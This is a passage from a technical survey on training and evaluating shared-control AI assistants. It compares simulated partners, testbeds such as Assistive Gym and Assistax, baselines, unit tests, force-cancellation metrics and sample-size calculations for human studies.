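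Their own algorithm separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. Its training repeats four steps:

1. From the history of the game, a network predicts the block at each location and the person's next action. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future return.
2. A search program uses the predictions to simulate possible continuations and chooses the assistant's action.
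3. After the game, the algorithm compares the predictions with the real plan and the person's real actions, and corrects the network.
4. It also trains the network to suggest the actions that the search preferred.

With the same clone, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the clone's building actions from 200 to 158. It did as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so the improvement did not come from extra computation during the game.

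The researchers also had to choose a human model to train the assistant with. They recorded 18 games by five people, with a human helper in half of the games. After three minutes, people working alone had finished 25% of a house on average. Partners trained purely for reward had finished about 80%, and the clone that best predicted human actions had finished 9%. A partner using piKL, which mixes imitation and search, had finished 26%, and the final assistant trained with this kind of partner.

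In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order. People needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone (one-sided test, $p < 0.05$). They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human helpers and 4.0 for an expert human. If the assistant built a wall too high and the person removed a block or two, it could remove the rest of the extra blocks.

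This is good evidence that training with one fixed partner can work for people when that partner is realistic, even with a vast number of goals. It doesn't show that the assistant's policy is optimal, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* describes the algorithm as effective in practice but without a guarantee of optimality. The assistant could also wait until it was fairly sure, which a copilot in a falling spacecraft can't do.

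### Data, computing time and users

A fixed partner is a sensible first choice if the designer has recordings of the intended users and those users are fairly alike. The recordings need not be extensive, as *AssistanceZero* and the study by Sha and colleagues show, but the partner must be competent enough for the assistant to succeed some of the time during training. If the users differ widely in skill, training with several partners is safer than training with one average partner. Clones of individual users can provide this variety, as they did for Schaff and Walter.

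Without recordings, the designer can generate a population of partners if a simulator and a reward are available. This still requires information about partners, but at an earlier stage, because someone has to decide how the partners may differ. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) points out that such methods need partner policies, demonstrations or a generative model of partners in advance.

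Co-training alone is risky for an assistant that has to work with new people immediately. It is more useful for producing the members of a population. It might also suit an operator who will spend weeks with one machine and can learn its conventions, but the studies above tested only short encounters.

Training time depends mainly on the simulator. Jha and colleagues could run up to 10 million steps a minute on one graphics processor, so 3 billion steps would take about five hours. At 1,000 steps a second, a plausible speed for a more detailed simulator, the same training would take 35 days. At that speed, a run of 30 million steps, the length that Kang and colleagues used for most of their methods, would take about eight hours. Training 32 partners and then an assistant, at 30 million steps each, would take 11 days. Saving early copies of the partners would add almost no time.

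If the environment will also change, the designer should vary it in training, for example by moving the landing site or changing the strength of the engines. If computing time is limited, a few partners with clearly different habits will probably help more than many similar ones. A designer with a few recordings of people can also add models that imitate them to the population. Carroll and colleagues note that these models don't each have to be accurate if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

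## Choosing a testbed

A testbed for shared control consists of a task, a simulator, a rule for combining the person's and the agent's actions, and a stand-in for the person. The choice of testbed limits what a designer can learn before anyone uses the real machine. For example, a fast simulation of a robot arm may not accurately reproduce contact between the arm and skin.

### What the two-controller model provides

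The formal models represent the person only as a policy $\pi_h(a^h \mid s, g)$, so in a simulator with the same structure, a ten-line script, a neural network or a person with a joystick can fill that role while the physics, the reward and the assistant stay the same. The swap is imperfect because a person has to judge the craft's position from a picture, while a network reads it as numbers. The simulator also has to slow down to real time for a person, so a 20-second episode takes 20 seconds to run.

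Simulated partners are repeatable, which makes comparisons more precise. A stored random seed fixes the landing site, the first push and the partner's random errors, so two assistants can face the same 100 episodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that assistant A succeeds in 60 of them and assistant B in 51. If each assistant had faced different episodes, a gap of nine could easily be luck ($p = 0.20$). With the same episodes, the designer can count those in which only one assistant succeeded. If A alone succeeded in 12 and B alone in 3, a gap this large would be much less likely to arise by luck ($p = 0.035$). A person can't repeat an episode under the same conditions, because she remembers the first attempt.

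The simulator also samples the partner's goal, so it can score whether the craft landed at the site the partner wanted and how much probability the assistant gave that site at each moment. In a study with people, the researcher has to assign the goals or ask about them afterwards.

Finally, the designer can change one trait of the partner while keeping the others fixed. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes ARAS, an assistant that helps people control a robot arm when they can give only limited input. In a simulated pick-and-place task, it succeeded in 99.8% of attempts when the user kept one goal and in over 96% when the user switched goals partway. After 50,000 simulated episodes, the same assistant worked on a real arm with 23 people, who made 90 attempts each.

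### Automata with a hidden choice

The smallest testbeds are useful for finding out why an assistant fails. Avraham and Mirsky tested their shared system on pairs of automata, one for the assistant and one for the black box. An automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each an action that leads to another state. The assistant can observe only its own automaton. This set-up and the learner, a recurrent neural network that can retain information from earlier steps, come from *Synthesizing Control for a System with Black Box Environment*, by Iosti, Peled and colleagues.

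The two automata move together under an agreement rule:

$$T(s^C, s^E, a^C, a^E) = \begin{cases} \bigl(a^C(s^C),\; a^C(s^E)\bigr) & \text{if the black box can take } a^C \text{ in } s^E \\ \bigl(s^C,\; a^E(s^E)\bigr) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $a(s)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. If the black box's current state allows the assistant's action, both automata take it and the step is a success. Otherwise the step is a failure, and the assistant stays where it is while the black box takes its own action.

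Avraham and Mirsky built three pairs, each with a different difficulty:

- In *Cases*, which has the hidden random choice described earlier, the assistant's only possible first action fails before the black box picks one of two branches.
- In *Strategy*, the assistant has to accept a further failure before the action it needs becomes available.
- In *Combination lock*, the assistant has to learn a fixed sequence of actions. A wrong choice at the second step leads to a dead end.

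Avraham and Mirsky expected the random branch in *Cases* to make an overall success rate above 50% hard to learn, but in their results the network failed in only 0.8% of steps without any help. This is probably because it could observe whether each action succeeded. One wrong guess reveals the branch, and the network can then follow the right path for the rest of the run.

### Asking for help, and when

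The researchers compared two kinds of oracle that the assistant can question:

$$O_{\text{teacher}} = \arg\max_{a \in A^C} G(s^C, a), \qquad O_{\text{expert}} = \arg\max_{a \in A^E} R(s^E, a).$$

The teacher knows the whole system and suggests the assistant action with the highest long-term return $G$. The expert knows only the black box and names the action with the highest immediate reward there. A driver who answers questions about her next move is closer to the expert, since she knows what she wants but not how the car's software should respond.

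Questions take up the person's time, so the assistant needs a rule for when to ask. The *entropy* rule estimates how much an answer would reduce the network's uncertainty about its action, which it measures by

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a),$$

and asks if the reduction exceeds 0.25. Suppose the network gives its three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. $H$ is then 0.39, and the assistant asks if the answer would settle the matter. With 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, $H$ is only 0.11 and the assistant acts alone. The *utility* rule is simpler: ask unless the network gives its preferred action a probability above 0.95. Both rules rely on the network's own confidence, so an assistant that is confidently wrong doesn't ask.

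The *reinforcement-learning* rule uses a separate Q-learner, which learns the value of asking and of not asking in each state and chooses between them. It receives 50 points for a success, loses 0.3 for a failure and receives another 50 whenever the last five actions have all succeeded. Unlike the other two rules, this one can learn that asking helps several steps later.

The table gives the percentage of failed steps with the teacher.

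| Method | Cases | Strategy | Combination lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 50 | 48 | 87 |
| Never ask | 0.8 | 47 | 98 |
| Always ask, in training only | 1.0 | 53 | 0.2 |
| Always ask, in training and testing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Entropy rule | 0.7 | 52 | 40 |
| Utility rule | 0.8 | 53 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement-learning rule | 0.8 | 8 | 3 |

In *Combination lock*, the right sequence never changes, so answers from training remain useful and the assistant can stop asking after training. The entropy rule's 40% is an average over five runs, each of which failed either almost always or never. In *Strategy*, answers help only if the assistant can still ask during testing. Only the reinforcement-learning rule learned to ask at the point where a failure is necessary, but its results varied widely between runs.

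The expert hurt performance in *Strategy*. An assistant that always followed the expert's advice failed in 99% of steps, because the expert recommended the action with the best immediate reward, which was the wrong one. In *Combination lock*, failures stayed between 86% and 88% with the expert, whichever rule the assistant used. A designer who plans to let the assistant question its user should therefore test it with an oracle that knows only as much as the user.

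These automata can separate difficulties that a larger task would mix together. They can't show how people would react to the questions, because the oracle answers at once, never tires and gives the same answer every time.

### Lunar Lander and other flight tasks

Avraham and Mirsky repeated the experiment in the version of Lunar Lander where the assistant controls only the fuel. They divided the craft's position and motion into 15,625 possible states. Both sides see the same state, so the teacher and the expert give the same advice.

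The assistant failed in 34% of steps when it never asked and in 24% to 29% when it used one of the three rules for deciding when to ask. In 200 steps, it asked about 18 questions with the entropy rule, about 20 with the utility rule and 190 with the reinforcement-learning rule. An assistant that always asked never failed, although the paper describes its results as very similar to those with the rules. Failure rates varied by 11 or 12 percentage points between runs, so the smaller improvements may be due to chance.

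The total reward, which measures the flight itself, was 212 without questions and 206 to 208 with the three rules. Asking questions reduced the number of failed steps but didn't improve the flights. A testbed should have an outcome measure like this one, which doesn't depend on how the assistant works.

Lunar Lander suits shared control mainly because the person and the agent act on the same craft. People can play it with a keyboard, and a moving landing site adds a secret goal. But the person has no physical contact with the craft, and a few discrete keys are a poor model of a surgical tool or a wheelchair joystick.

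More realistic flight tasks exist, but researchers have used them little so far to study shared control. *Autonomous Flight Arcade Challenge* (Tylkin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents seven, such as flying a plane through a narrow canyon or bringing a jet up to a tanker to refuel. People and learning agents can both play them, and the software records human play. The paper suggests using the tasks to study shared control but reports no such experiments. The single-player tasks give one controller the whole aircraft, and the two-player tasks are contests between drones. A designer would have to add the second controller, the combination rule and a secret goal.

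### A simulated patient

In robotic care, the person and the robot have separate bodies, but they touch. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates six tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm, feeding, giving a drink, dressing, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. Each simulated person has one of three impairments, which the program picks at random. A tremor shakes the arm or head by up to 20 degrees, weakness can cut joint strength to as little as a quarter of normal, and a limited range of motion can halve how far the joints bend.

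The robot's reward is the sum of a task reward and a preference reward. The preference reward subtracts points for moving fast, pressing hard or spilling food on the person. Its weights are the same for everyone, so the robot learns what people are assumed to like in general, not what a particular person wants.

The simulated person held still in one set of experiments and learned alongside the robot in another. Co-training raised the success rate from 24% to 81% for washing and from 26% to 89% for dressing, and by an average of 30 percentage points over five tasks. Some improvement is plausible, because a person who turns her arm towards the robot makes an itch easier to reach.

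The size of the improvement is less certain. For each task and condition, Erickson and colleagues report the success rate of the robot that earned the most reward out of four. In four of the five tasks, that robot differed between the two conditions, so the comparison mixes the effect of an active person with the effect of changing robots. Each co-trained robot was also tested only with its training partner, so the scores may partly reflect conventions specific to that pair, like those that failed in *Overcooked*.

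### Putting a person in the patient's place

In *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), real people controlled the robot's partner, a simulated patient. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and held two controllers, and the patient's head, waist and arms followed the participant's movements. Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 tried four of the care tasks with two robots.

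Two robots that had learned only from simulated patients were tested with people. Average success for the wheelchair-mounted Jaco arm fell from 46% in simulation to 16% with people, while the PR2 did about as well with people (50%) as in simulation (46%). Some failures were obvious to anyone watching, such as when the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash or the Jaco arm ended up behind the wheelchair.

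The researchers traced the problem to the bodies of the simulated patients. All the men were one height and all the women another, and nobody bent at the waist. When the researchers varied torso height and waist angle in training, success with real people rose to 37% for the Jaco arm and 55% for the PR2. Robots trained with and without this variation had scored about the same with simulated patients, so a designer could not have used those scores to choose between them.

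The improvement was partial, since neither robot met the success criterion for washing before or after the change. Participants also practised only with the improved robots, which may have given those robots a slight advantage. Still, a small study with 16 trials per person exposed a fault that had not shown up in thousands of simulated trials.

Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) point out in *Human-Robot Gym* that live partners are too slow for training from scratch. Each *Assistive Gym* robot trained for 10 million steps, which at ten steps a second would take a person more than 11 days without a break.

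### Replaying recorded movement

*Human-Robot Gym* instead simulates the person by replaying motion-capture recordings of real people doing the same task. Its eight tasks include handing over objects, lifting something together and stacking.

A recording can't wait for a slow robot, so Thumm and colleagues added idle phases. If the person reaches the point $t_I$ where she needs the robot to do something, the program stops advancing the recording and plays it at

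$$t_A = t_I + \sum_i v_i \sin\bigl((t - t_I)\,\omega_i\bigr)$$

until the robot has done its part. The recording then runs gently back and forth around the waiting point, and the person sways a little instead of freezing.

The software also contains a safety shield, which runs 25 checks during each robot action. At each check, it calculates how the robot could stop, and it allows the next small movement only if the robot could still stop safely afterwards. For tasks that need contact, another mode slows the robot to 5 millimetres a second before it touches the person. A designer can therefore measure how well an assistant performs under the restrictions it would face on a real robot.

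The researchers trained the robots on seven of the nine recordings of joint lifting and tested them on the other two, to find out whether they memorise the recordings. Success was only slightly lower with the new recordings. This is encouraging evidence that the robots can handle variation in movement, but the test is easy. Apart from the pauses, the person in a recording makes the same movements whatever the robot does. She can't pull back, change her grip or start leaving the work to the robot, so the test gives little evidence of how the robots would perform with partners who react.

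### Many partners for one robot

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) is a testbed for ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with a teammate one has never met. A robot arm learns to scratch a simulated patient's itch, brush their teeth, feed them, wash their arm or lift their weak arm into place. The patient is a humanoid that controls three joints of its right arm in the scratching, washing and lifting tasks, and two joints of its head in the brushing and feeding tasks. It can have the same kinds of impairment as in *Assistive Gym*.

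The robot and the humanoid share one reward, most of which depends on what the robot does. In the scratching task, the robot earns points for getting close to the itch, then for pressing with about 3 newtons while moving at about 0.1 metres per second. The humanoid can help by lifting its arm to expose the spot.

The lifting task is the closest of the five to shared control in the strict sense, because the humanoid's muscles and the robot's hook both move the same arm and each can directly help or hinder the other. In the other tasks, the person's body is mostly a moving target for the robot.

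Unlike in *Assistive Gym*, each humanoid has its own preferences about force, speed and repeated touching. A humanoid prefers a certain range of speeds, for example, and the robot earns the full speed reward inside it. Outside the range, the reward is multiplied by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x - c)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

where $x$ is the robot's speed, $c$ is the middle of the range and $w$ is half its width. With the default range of 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, a robot moving at 0.18 earns 14% of the full amount. The formula has a jump in it. Just outside the range the robot earns only 61%, so going very slightly too fast loses more than a third of the speed reward.

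Preferences double the highest possible score in scratching and washing and raise it by 40% in the other tasks. The robot receives the partner's preferences as seven numbers, along with the exact position of the target. *Assistax* therefore tests whether a robot can act on preferences it has not seen before, but not whether it can work out what someone wants, which is the central problem in Lunar Lander with a secret landing site.

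### Training on five and testing on 625

To create the partners, the researchers trained robots and humanoids together with different preferences and impairments. They then discarded the robots and froze the humanoids, which left 630 partners for each task. Anyone can download them, so different research groups can test their assistants with the same partners.

They next trained a new robot with five of the partners and tested it with the other 625. If $J(\pi, \pi_i)$ is the robot's average return with partner $i$, the *coordination gap* is

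$$\frac{1}{5} \sum_{i \in \text{train}} J(\pi, \pi_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{625} \sum_{j \in \text{test}} J(\pi, \pi_j).$$

Hinckeldey and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by training the robot with the five partners that cared most about speed, so it had little experience of partners that cared more about force or touch. It scored clearly worse with the test partners. Almost all of the drop was in the preference reward, so the robot still did the job about as well, but not in the way the new partner liked.

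The gap shrank considerably when the researchers trained with more partners or picked the training partners at random. Its size therefore depends on how the designer divides the partners between training and testing. A random division tests how the robot copes with new people much like those it has met. The harder division is closer to testing how it would cope if it were moved to another care home with different residents.

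The gap may also overstate the failure to generalise. A robot can satisfy a preference about speed whenever it moves, but a preference about force only while it is touching the person. Partners that care most about speed may therefore be easier to satisfy, so even a robot trained with all 630 might score higher with them. Training another robot on the test partners would show how much of the gap is avoidable.

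The robot in this test also had no memory, so unlike an assistant in the repeated matching game, it could not identify its partner's convention during an episode. Some of the humanoids do have conventions. When the researchers paired 32 robots and humanoids from different training runs, at least one toothbrushing humanoid worked well only with the robot it had trained with. An assistant with memory might do better with partners like this, though memory didn't improve results when robots and humanoids trained together.

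### Speed and physical realism

A population of 630 partners is practical only if training is fast. A typical run of 40 million steps takes about 20 minutes in *Assistax*. If each partner needs its own run and the runs are done one after another, training all 630 takes almost nine days. Hinckeldey and colleagues put the same run at about 8.3 hours in *Assistive Gym*, where training the population would take more than seven months.

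The paper calls this 25-fold difference indicative, since the two systems also differ in how they divide work between processors. The 20 minutes is also an estimate, based on the first few updates of each run. The paper's larger figure, a speedup of up to 412 times, is for simulation without learning. It compares 1,024 copies of the washing task on one graphics processor with a single copy of *Assistive Gym* on an ordinary processor. Each *Assistax* copy runs more slowly, at about 39 steps a second compared with 97, so the speedup comes from running many copies at once.

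This speed requires simpler physics. The physics engine slows down sharply as the number of possible collisions grows, so every object in *Assistax* is rigid and has a basic shape, such as a box or a capsule. *Assistax* also switches off collisions between parts that its designers thought unlikely to meet. If they were wrong, the robot could learn a movement that passes through the wheelchair. Users can switch these collisions back on, but this slows training.

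Soft materials are harder to simulate. In *Assistive Gym*, most tasks took 2 to 19 hours to train, but dressing took about six days because of the cloth. *Assistax* has no dressing task, and its sponge and skin are rigid, so a force that works in the simulation may feel quite different on a real arm. The simulated robot also receives the exact angle of each of the person's joints, which a real robot would have to estimate from cameras or other sensors.

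More detailed physics would not have prevented the failures in the virtual-reality study, however. The simulated patients had the wrong heights and didn't bend, and drawing a few random numbers at the start of each episode corrected both. It therefore makes sense to vary the partner's body and behaviour before simulating soft skin and cloth. A designer can compare training methods in a fast simulator, then check the best few assistants in a slower one with realistic contact, and with a real person as the partner.

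For an assistant that has to infer a goal, a version of Lunar Lander with a secret landing site is still a better start than the care simulators, because those simulators give the robot the information it needs. For an assistant that will meet many different patients, *Assistax* has the most partners. None of these public testbeds combines a shared body, a secret goal and realistic touch, so a designer whose machine involves all three will have to use more than one testbed or build her own.

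| Testbed | One body or two | Hidden goal | Partner | Slot for a live person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement automata | No bodies; two linked automata | A hidden state, not a goal | A script, sometimes with a random branch | No |
| Lunar Lander | One | Only in versions with a secret landing site | Scripts, imitations of people, learned pilots | Yes, with a keyboard or joystick |
| Autonomous Flight Arcade | One aircraft per player | No | None for shared control | Yes, but as the only pilot |
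| ARAS pick-and-place | One | Yes, and it can change | A simulated user | Yes, on a real arm |
| *Overcooked* | Two | No | Imitations of people, learned cooks | Yes |
| Assistive Gym | Two, in contact | No | A still or co-trained patient | Yes, through Assistive VR Gym |
| Human-Robot Gym | Two, sometimes holding one object | No | Replayed human movement | Needs an added interface |
| Assistax | Two, in contact | No; the robot sees the preferences | 630 learned humanoids per task | Needs an added interface |

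## Testing the assistant with held-out partners and people

Simulated tests need only computing time, so a designer can use them to reject weak assistants before recruiting volunteers. Tests with people take longer and involve fewer trials, but only they can show whether the assistant helps its intended users.

### Three baselines

If a pilot and her assistant land 80% of the time, the assistant has added nothing if she also lands 80% of the time without it. A test therefore needs at least three baselines:

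- *Person alone*: she operates the machine in the ordinary way.
- *Assistant alone*: it receives no commands.
- *Assistant switched off*: the whole system stays in place but passes every command through unchanged, like the placebo that Schaff and Walter used.

A person can perform differently alone than when using the system with the assistant's corrections switched off. For example, the assistant's camera software might delay every command by a tenth of a second, even when the corrections are off. Comparing the assistant with the switched-off system shows whether its corrections help, while comparing it with the person alone shows whether the whole system is worth installing despite the delay.

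*SAPS* (2026) reports two of these baselines for a robot whose neural network turns images and instructions into movements. In real-world tests, the robot alone succeeded in 8% of attempts, and people operating it by remote control succeeded in 35%. Together they succeeded in 64% to 77%, depending on the combination rule. In simulation, however, blending succeeded in 44% of attempts, the same as people alone.

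A team can also do worse than either of its members. In the nut-threading simulations of Sha and colleagues, the guided-diffusion assistant trained on expert data and the simulated expert each reached 61% progress alone, but only 28% together. Without both solo baselines, a designer might blame the low score on a hard task, when the cause was how the system combined the two.

### Crossing assistants with partners

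The next test pairs every assistant with every simulated partner, as Sha and colleagues did with their five partners. At least one partner should be held out, meaning no assistant trained with it. Here is an example with invented success rates.

| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant switched off | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Assistant trained with A | 95% | 55% | 48% |
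| Assistant trained with B | 70% | 85% | 72% |

The diagonal cells, 95% and 85%, pair each assistant with its own training partner, so they show whether training worked. The other cells show whether the assistant can help a partner it didn't train with.

Partners differ in skill, so it makes sense to compare scores within a column before comparing them across a row. The assistant trained with A has the highest score in the table, but B and C do slightly worse with it than without help. The assistant trained with B improves every partner's score by at least 22 percentage points. It is the better choice, but a designer who looked only at the diagonal would choose the assistant trained with A.

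If an assistant scores poorly across its whole row, including the diagonal, its training probably failed. If every assistant scores poorly with one partner, that partner may be too incompetent for any assistant to help. Repeating the tests with several training runs of each assistant shows how much of a gap in scores is due to luck.

A partner stops being held out once its scores influence the design. If a designer tries twenty reward settings and keeps the one that works best with partner C, C's score will overstate the assistant's performance. She needs some partners for choosing between assistants and others for the final test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their simulations with a sphere and a cube. They used the same score to select saved versions of their assistants and to report the results, with no independent data to check the choice. How partners are divided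 also matters, as the held-out test in *Assistax* showed.

### Tests for particular situations

An average over many episodes can hide a failure that occurs only in unusual situations. To find such failures, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, adapted *unit tests*, which programmers use to check whether a program gives the right output for a particular input. They placed agents for *Overcooked* in situations where the right response was obvious and checked whether the agents responded correctly.

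| What the test varies | Situation | The agent passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on the counter | Delivers it |
| State | An object it needs is on the counter | Picks it up |
| State | It is holding the wrong object | Puts it down |
| State | It starts in an unlikely place | Keeps playing normally |
| State | The counters hold an unusual number of objects | Keeps playing normally |
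| Partner | The partner blocks the supply of an object it needs | Takes one from the counter |
| Partner | Both hold the same object and the partner is closer to using it | Puts its own down |
| Partner | It is in the partner's way | Moves |
| Partner, over time | The partner stands still | Takes over the partner's work |
| Partner, over time | The partner acts at random | Takes over the partner's work |

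In the state tests, the right response is roughly the same whoever the partner is, but in the last two tests the agent has to watch the partner for a while before it can tell what is wrong. Knott and colleagues created several versions of each situation, with objects and players in slightly different places, because such details can change what a neural network does. They ran each test 50 times and scored it by the proportion of successes.

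They then trained agents in four new kitchens with different partners and starting positions. No agent scored above 65%. A hand-written planning program scored 86% on the state tests and 95% on the partner tests, so high scores were possible. The program also scored 75% on the tests that require watching the partner over time, although it had almost no memory. Those tests may therefore measure general competence more than the ability to recognise a partner.

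Knott and colleagues compared these test scores with the average reward that each agent earned with 20 held-out partners, half of them clones of people and half planning programs. The two measures often gave conflicting results. Starting training episodes from situations in recorded human games improved the test scores, but left the average reward unchanged when the training partner was a clone and lowered it when the partner was a planning program. Agents trained with a mixture of clones and planning programs earned a higher average reward than agents trained with a population of clones, but their test scores were no better. The researchers think the reward was higher because the held-out partners were the same kind of mixture.

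Knott and colleagues first tried to test robustness by pairing agents with people, but found that people varied so much that learning anything would have required huge samples. The problem with searching automatically for the worst possible partner is that such a partner could block the serving counter all game, so no agent could score.

Unit tests cover only the failures that someone has thought of. The researchers also left out situations with more than one reasonable response, which are common in shared control. Some clear tests are still possible for Lunar Lander. If the pilot lets go of the keys while the craft is high and level, it should not crash within two seconds. If she has been steering right and then holds left, the craft should soon start moving left. An assistant that puts too much weight on its first guess about the landing site would fail the second test, even if its average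 score were good because simulated pilots rarely change their minds.

### Interleaving trials with people

People improve with practice, so the order of trials can make the assistant appear to affect performance when it doesn't. Suppose a pilot's chance of success rises by two percentage points with every attempt, whether or not the assistant is on. If she makes ten attempts without it and then ten with it, the assistant will appear to add 20 points, but only 2 if she alternates. If half the participants start with the assistant and half without it, the practice effect cancels out on average.

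Sha and colleagues interleaved assisted and unassisted attempts for this reason, but habits carry over from one attempt to the next. A person who has just let the assistant do the fine steering may be slow to resume it herself, which makes the assistant look better than it is. She also never has long enough with the assistant to get used to it. When long-term use matters, giving each condition to a different group is better, although this takes more people.

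The participants should be held out too. Zhang and colleagues tested six trained assistants with two operators, whose movements they had already used to calibrate the link between the hand-held device and the simulation. This was reasonable for a first trial, but the link may suit other people less well. Their starting procedure is easy to copy. Each attempt began only after the operator had brought the instrument within a centimetre of the starting point and held it still for half a second, so none had a head start.

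### Success, time and interventions

*Success* needs a definition that doesn't depend on how the assistant works, such as landing between the flags within 20 seconds. *Completion time* is harder to interpret because researchers often average it over successful attempts only. In the simulations in *SAPS*, the robot acting alone had the shortest completion time, 13 seconds, but it failed in 92% of attempts. It may have succeeded only when the task was easy. Researchers can address this by counting each failure as lasting until the time limit, or by comparing times only on starting positions where both methods succeeded.

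*Intervention rate* has two opposite meanings. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues counted how often the assistant changed the person's command, whereas *SAPS* measures the percentage of time under human control. *AURA* (2026), which studies robots that navigate city streets, calls the second measure the "human operation ratio". It reports a ratio 19.2% lower than a baseline's, but the calculation assumes that every human takeover lasts two seconds. If people kept control longer with one system than the other, the comparison would change.

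A person may intervene rarely because the assistant is doing what she wants or because she has given up. The intervention rate is therefore most useful alongside success and the person's own account.

### Effort and opposition

When a person and a robot push on one instrument, a designer can measure how much each contributes. Zhang and colleagues add up the size of each force over time, and do the same for the combined force:

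$$E_h = \int \lVert F^h \rVert\, dt, \qquad E_a = \int \lVert F^a \rVert\, dt, \qquad E_{\text{both}} = \int \lVert F^h + F^a \rVert\, dt.$$

The person's share of the effort and the proportion of effort that cancels are then

$$\text{share} = \frac{E_h}{E_h + E_a}, \qquad \text{cancellation} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{both}}}{E_h + E_a}.$$

The *force cosine* compares directions only. It is 1 when the forces point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are directly opposed.

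Suppose the person pushes with 3 newtons along one axis and the robot pushes with 2 newtons in the opposite direction. Her share is $3/5 = 0.6$ and the cosine is −1. The two exert 5 newtons in total, but the net force on the instrument is only 1 newton, so 80% of the effort cancels. If the robot had pushed in the same direction as her, her share would still be 0.6, but the cosine would be 1 and nothing would cancel. The share therefore can't show whether the two are cooperating.

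The cosine has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the forces. If the robot pushes back with only 0.1 newtons, the cosine is still −1 even though just 6% of the effort cancels. Cancellation can also mislead. Forces of 3 and 4 newtons at right angles combine to 5 newtons, so 29% of the effort cancels even though neither side is resisting the other. It is therefore best to report all three measures.

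In the trials with real operators, only one of the six assistants had a positive average cosine, and with the worst, 86% of the effort cancelled. Some opposition is useful, for example when the robot slows the instrument near an obstacle, but this much suggests that the person and the robot were struggling for control. The person's share doesn't reveal this, because it ranged from 0.40 to 0.63 across the six assistants, which looks like a fair division of labour.

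These figures are also limited because they show that the person's commands conflicted with the robot's, but not how hard she pushed. The device had no force sensor, so Zhang and colleagues calculated her force from the differences in position and speed between her stylus and the simulated instrument. If she held the stylus still while the robot moved the instrument away, the calculation would record her as pushing back.

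### Workload and the sense of control

Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The "raw" score is the plain average of the six ratings, often on a scale of 0 to 100, and lower is better. Sha and colleagues gave participants the questionnaire after all the trials. Asking after each condition would rely less on memory but is harder when the conditions alternate.

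Researchers can measure the *sense of control* by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "I was in control of the craft", on a scale from 1 to 7. This sense is separate from how much control people had and, as the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues showed, from which method they prefer. Researchers therefore can't infer one of these from another.

### How many trials are enough

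Suppose people succeed 70% of the time without the assistant and 90% of the time with it. A small study could easily miss this difference. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is really there, with a 5% risk of reporting one that isn't. The number of independent trials per condition is then about

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

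where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. For 70% and 90% this gives 62. For 80% and 90% it gives 199, so halving the difference more than triples the number of trials. With only ten trials per condition, seven successes against nine would be no evidence of a difference ($p = 0.58$).

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but a skilled pilot tends to succeed repeatedly and a novice tends to fail repeatedly. If each person makes $m$ attempts and any two of her results have a correlation of $\rho$, the designer has to multiply $n$ by

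$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If each person makes ten attempts and the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.2 (an invented figure), the number of trials needed rises by a factor of 2.8, to 174 per condition, or about 18 people. Sixty trials by six people would provide only about as much information as 21 independent trials.

This calculation applies when each condition has its own participants. If everyone tries both conditions, a person's general skill affects both scores and largely cancels out, so fewer people may be enough. A simple analysis tests whether the average difference between each person's two success rates is above zero. But people also vary in how much the assistant helps them, and only testing more people can reduce the uncertainty this causes. Zhang and colleagues collected 60 episodes from two people and rightly call the results evidence of feasibility, not findings about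 operators in general.

Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. Ten attempts without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate as high as 26%, and 60 are compatible with 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a designer needs about 300 independent attempts without a crash. Few human studies are that large, so evidence about rare crashes has to come mainly from simulation and targeted tests.

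### Putting a person into the partner's slot

A simulator built for training usually lacks what a human study needs, such as a display, keyboard controls, consent forms and a way to store the results. Three recent software packages supply these and let people take part through a web browser.

*SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a wrapper for any simulator with the standard Gymnasium commands. The wrapper adds a web page for participants, records the data and connects to recruitment services. Of the eight possible uses the paper lists, the closest to shared control is "action delegation", in which a person and a learning agent hand over control of a small car in a valley. The team's *Towards an Experimentation Platform for Hybrid Human-AI Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) presents an initial version and says that its communication channels could let one side override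 the other's actions. Both papers offer designs and illustrations but no results from participants, so they don't show how well the software works in a fast task.

Speed is a problem because each key press has to travel to a server and the new picture has to come back. *NiceWebRL* (Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by computing the outcome of every possible key press in advance. The browser stores the resulting pictures and shows the right one as soon as the person acts. The server then computes the next set. If the person has an artificial partner, the software includes the partner's action in the calculation, so for the person the partner is part of the environment.

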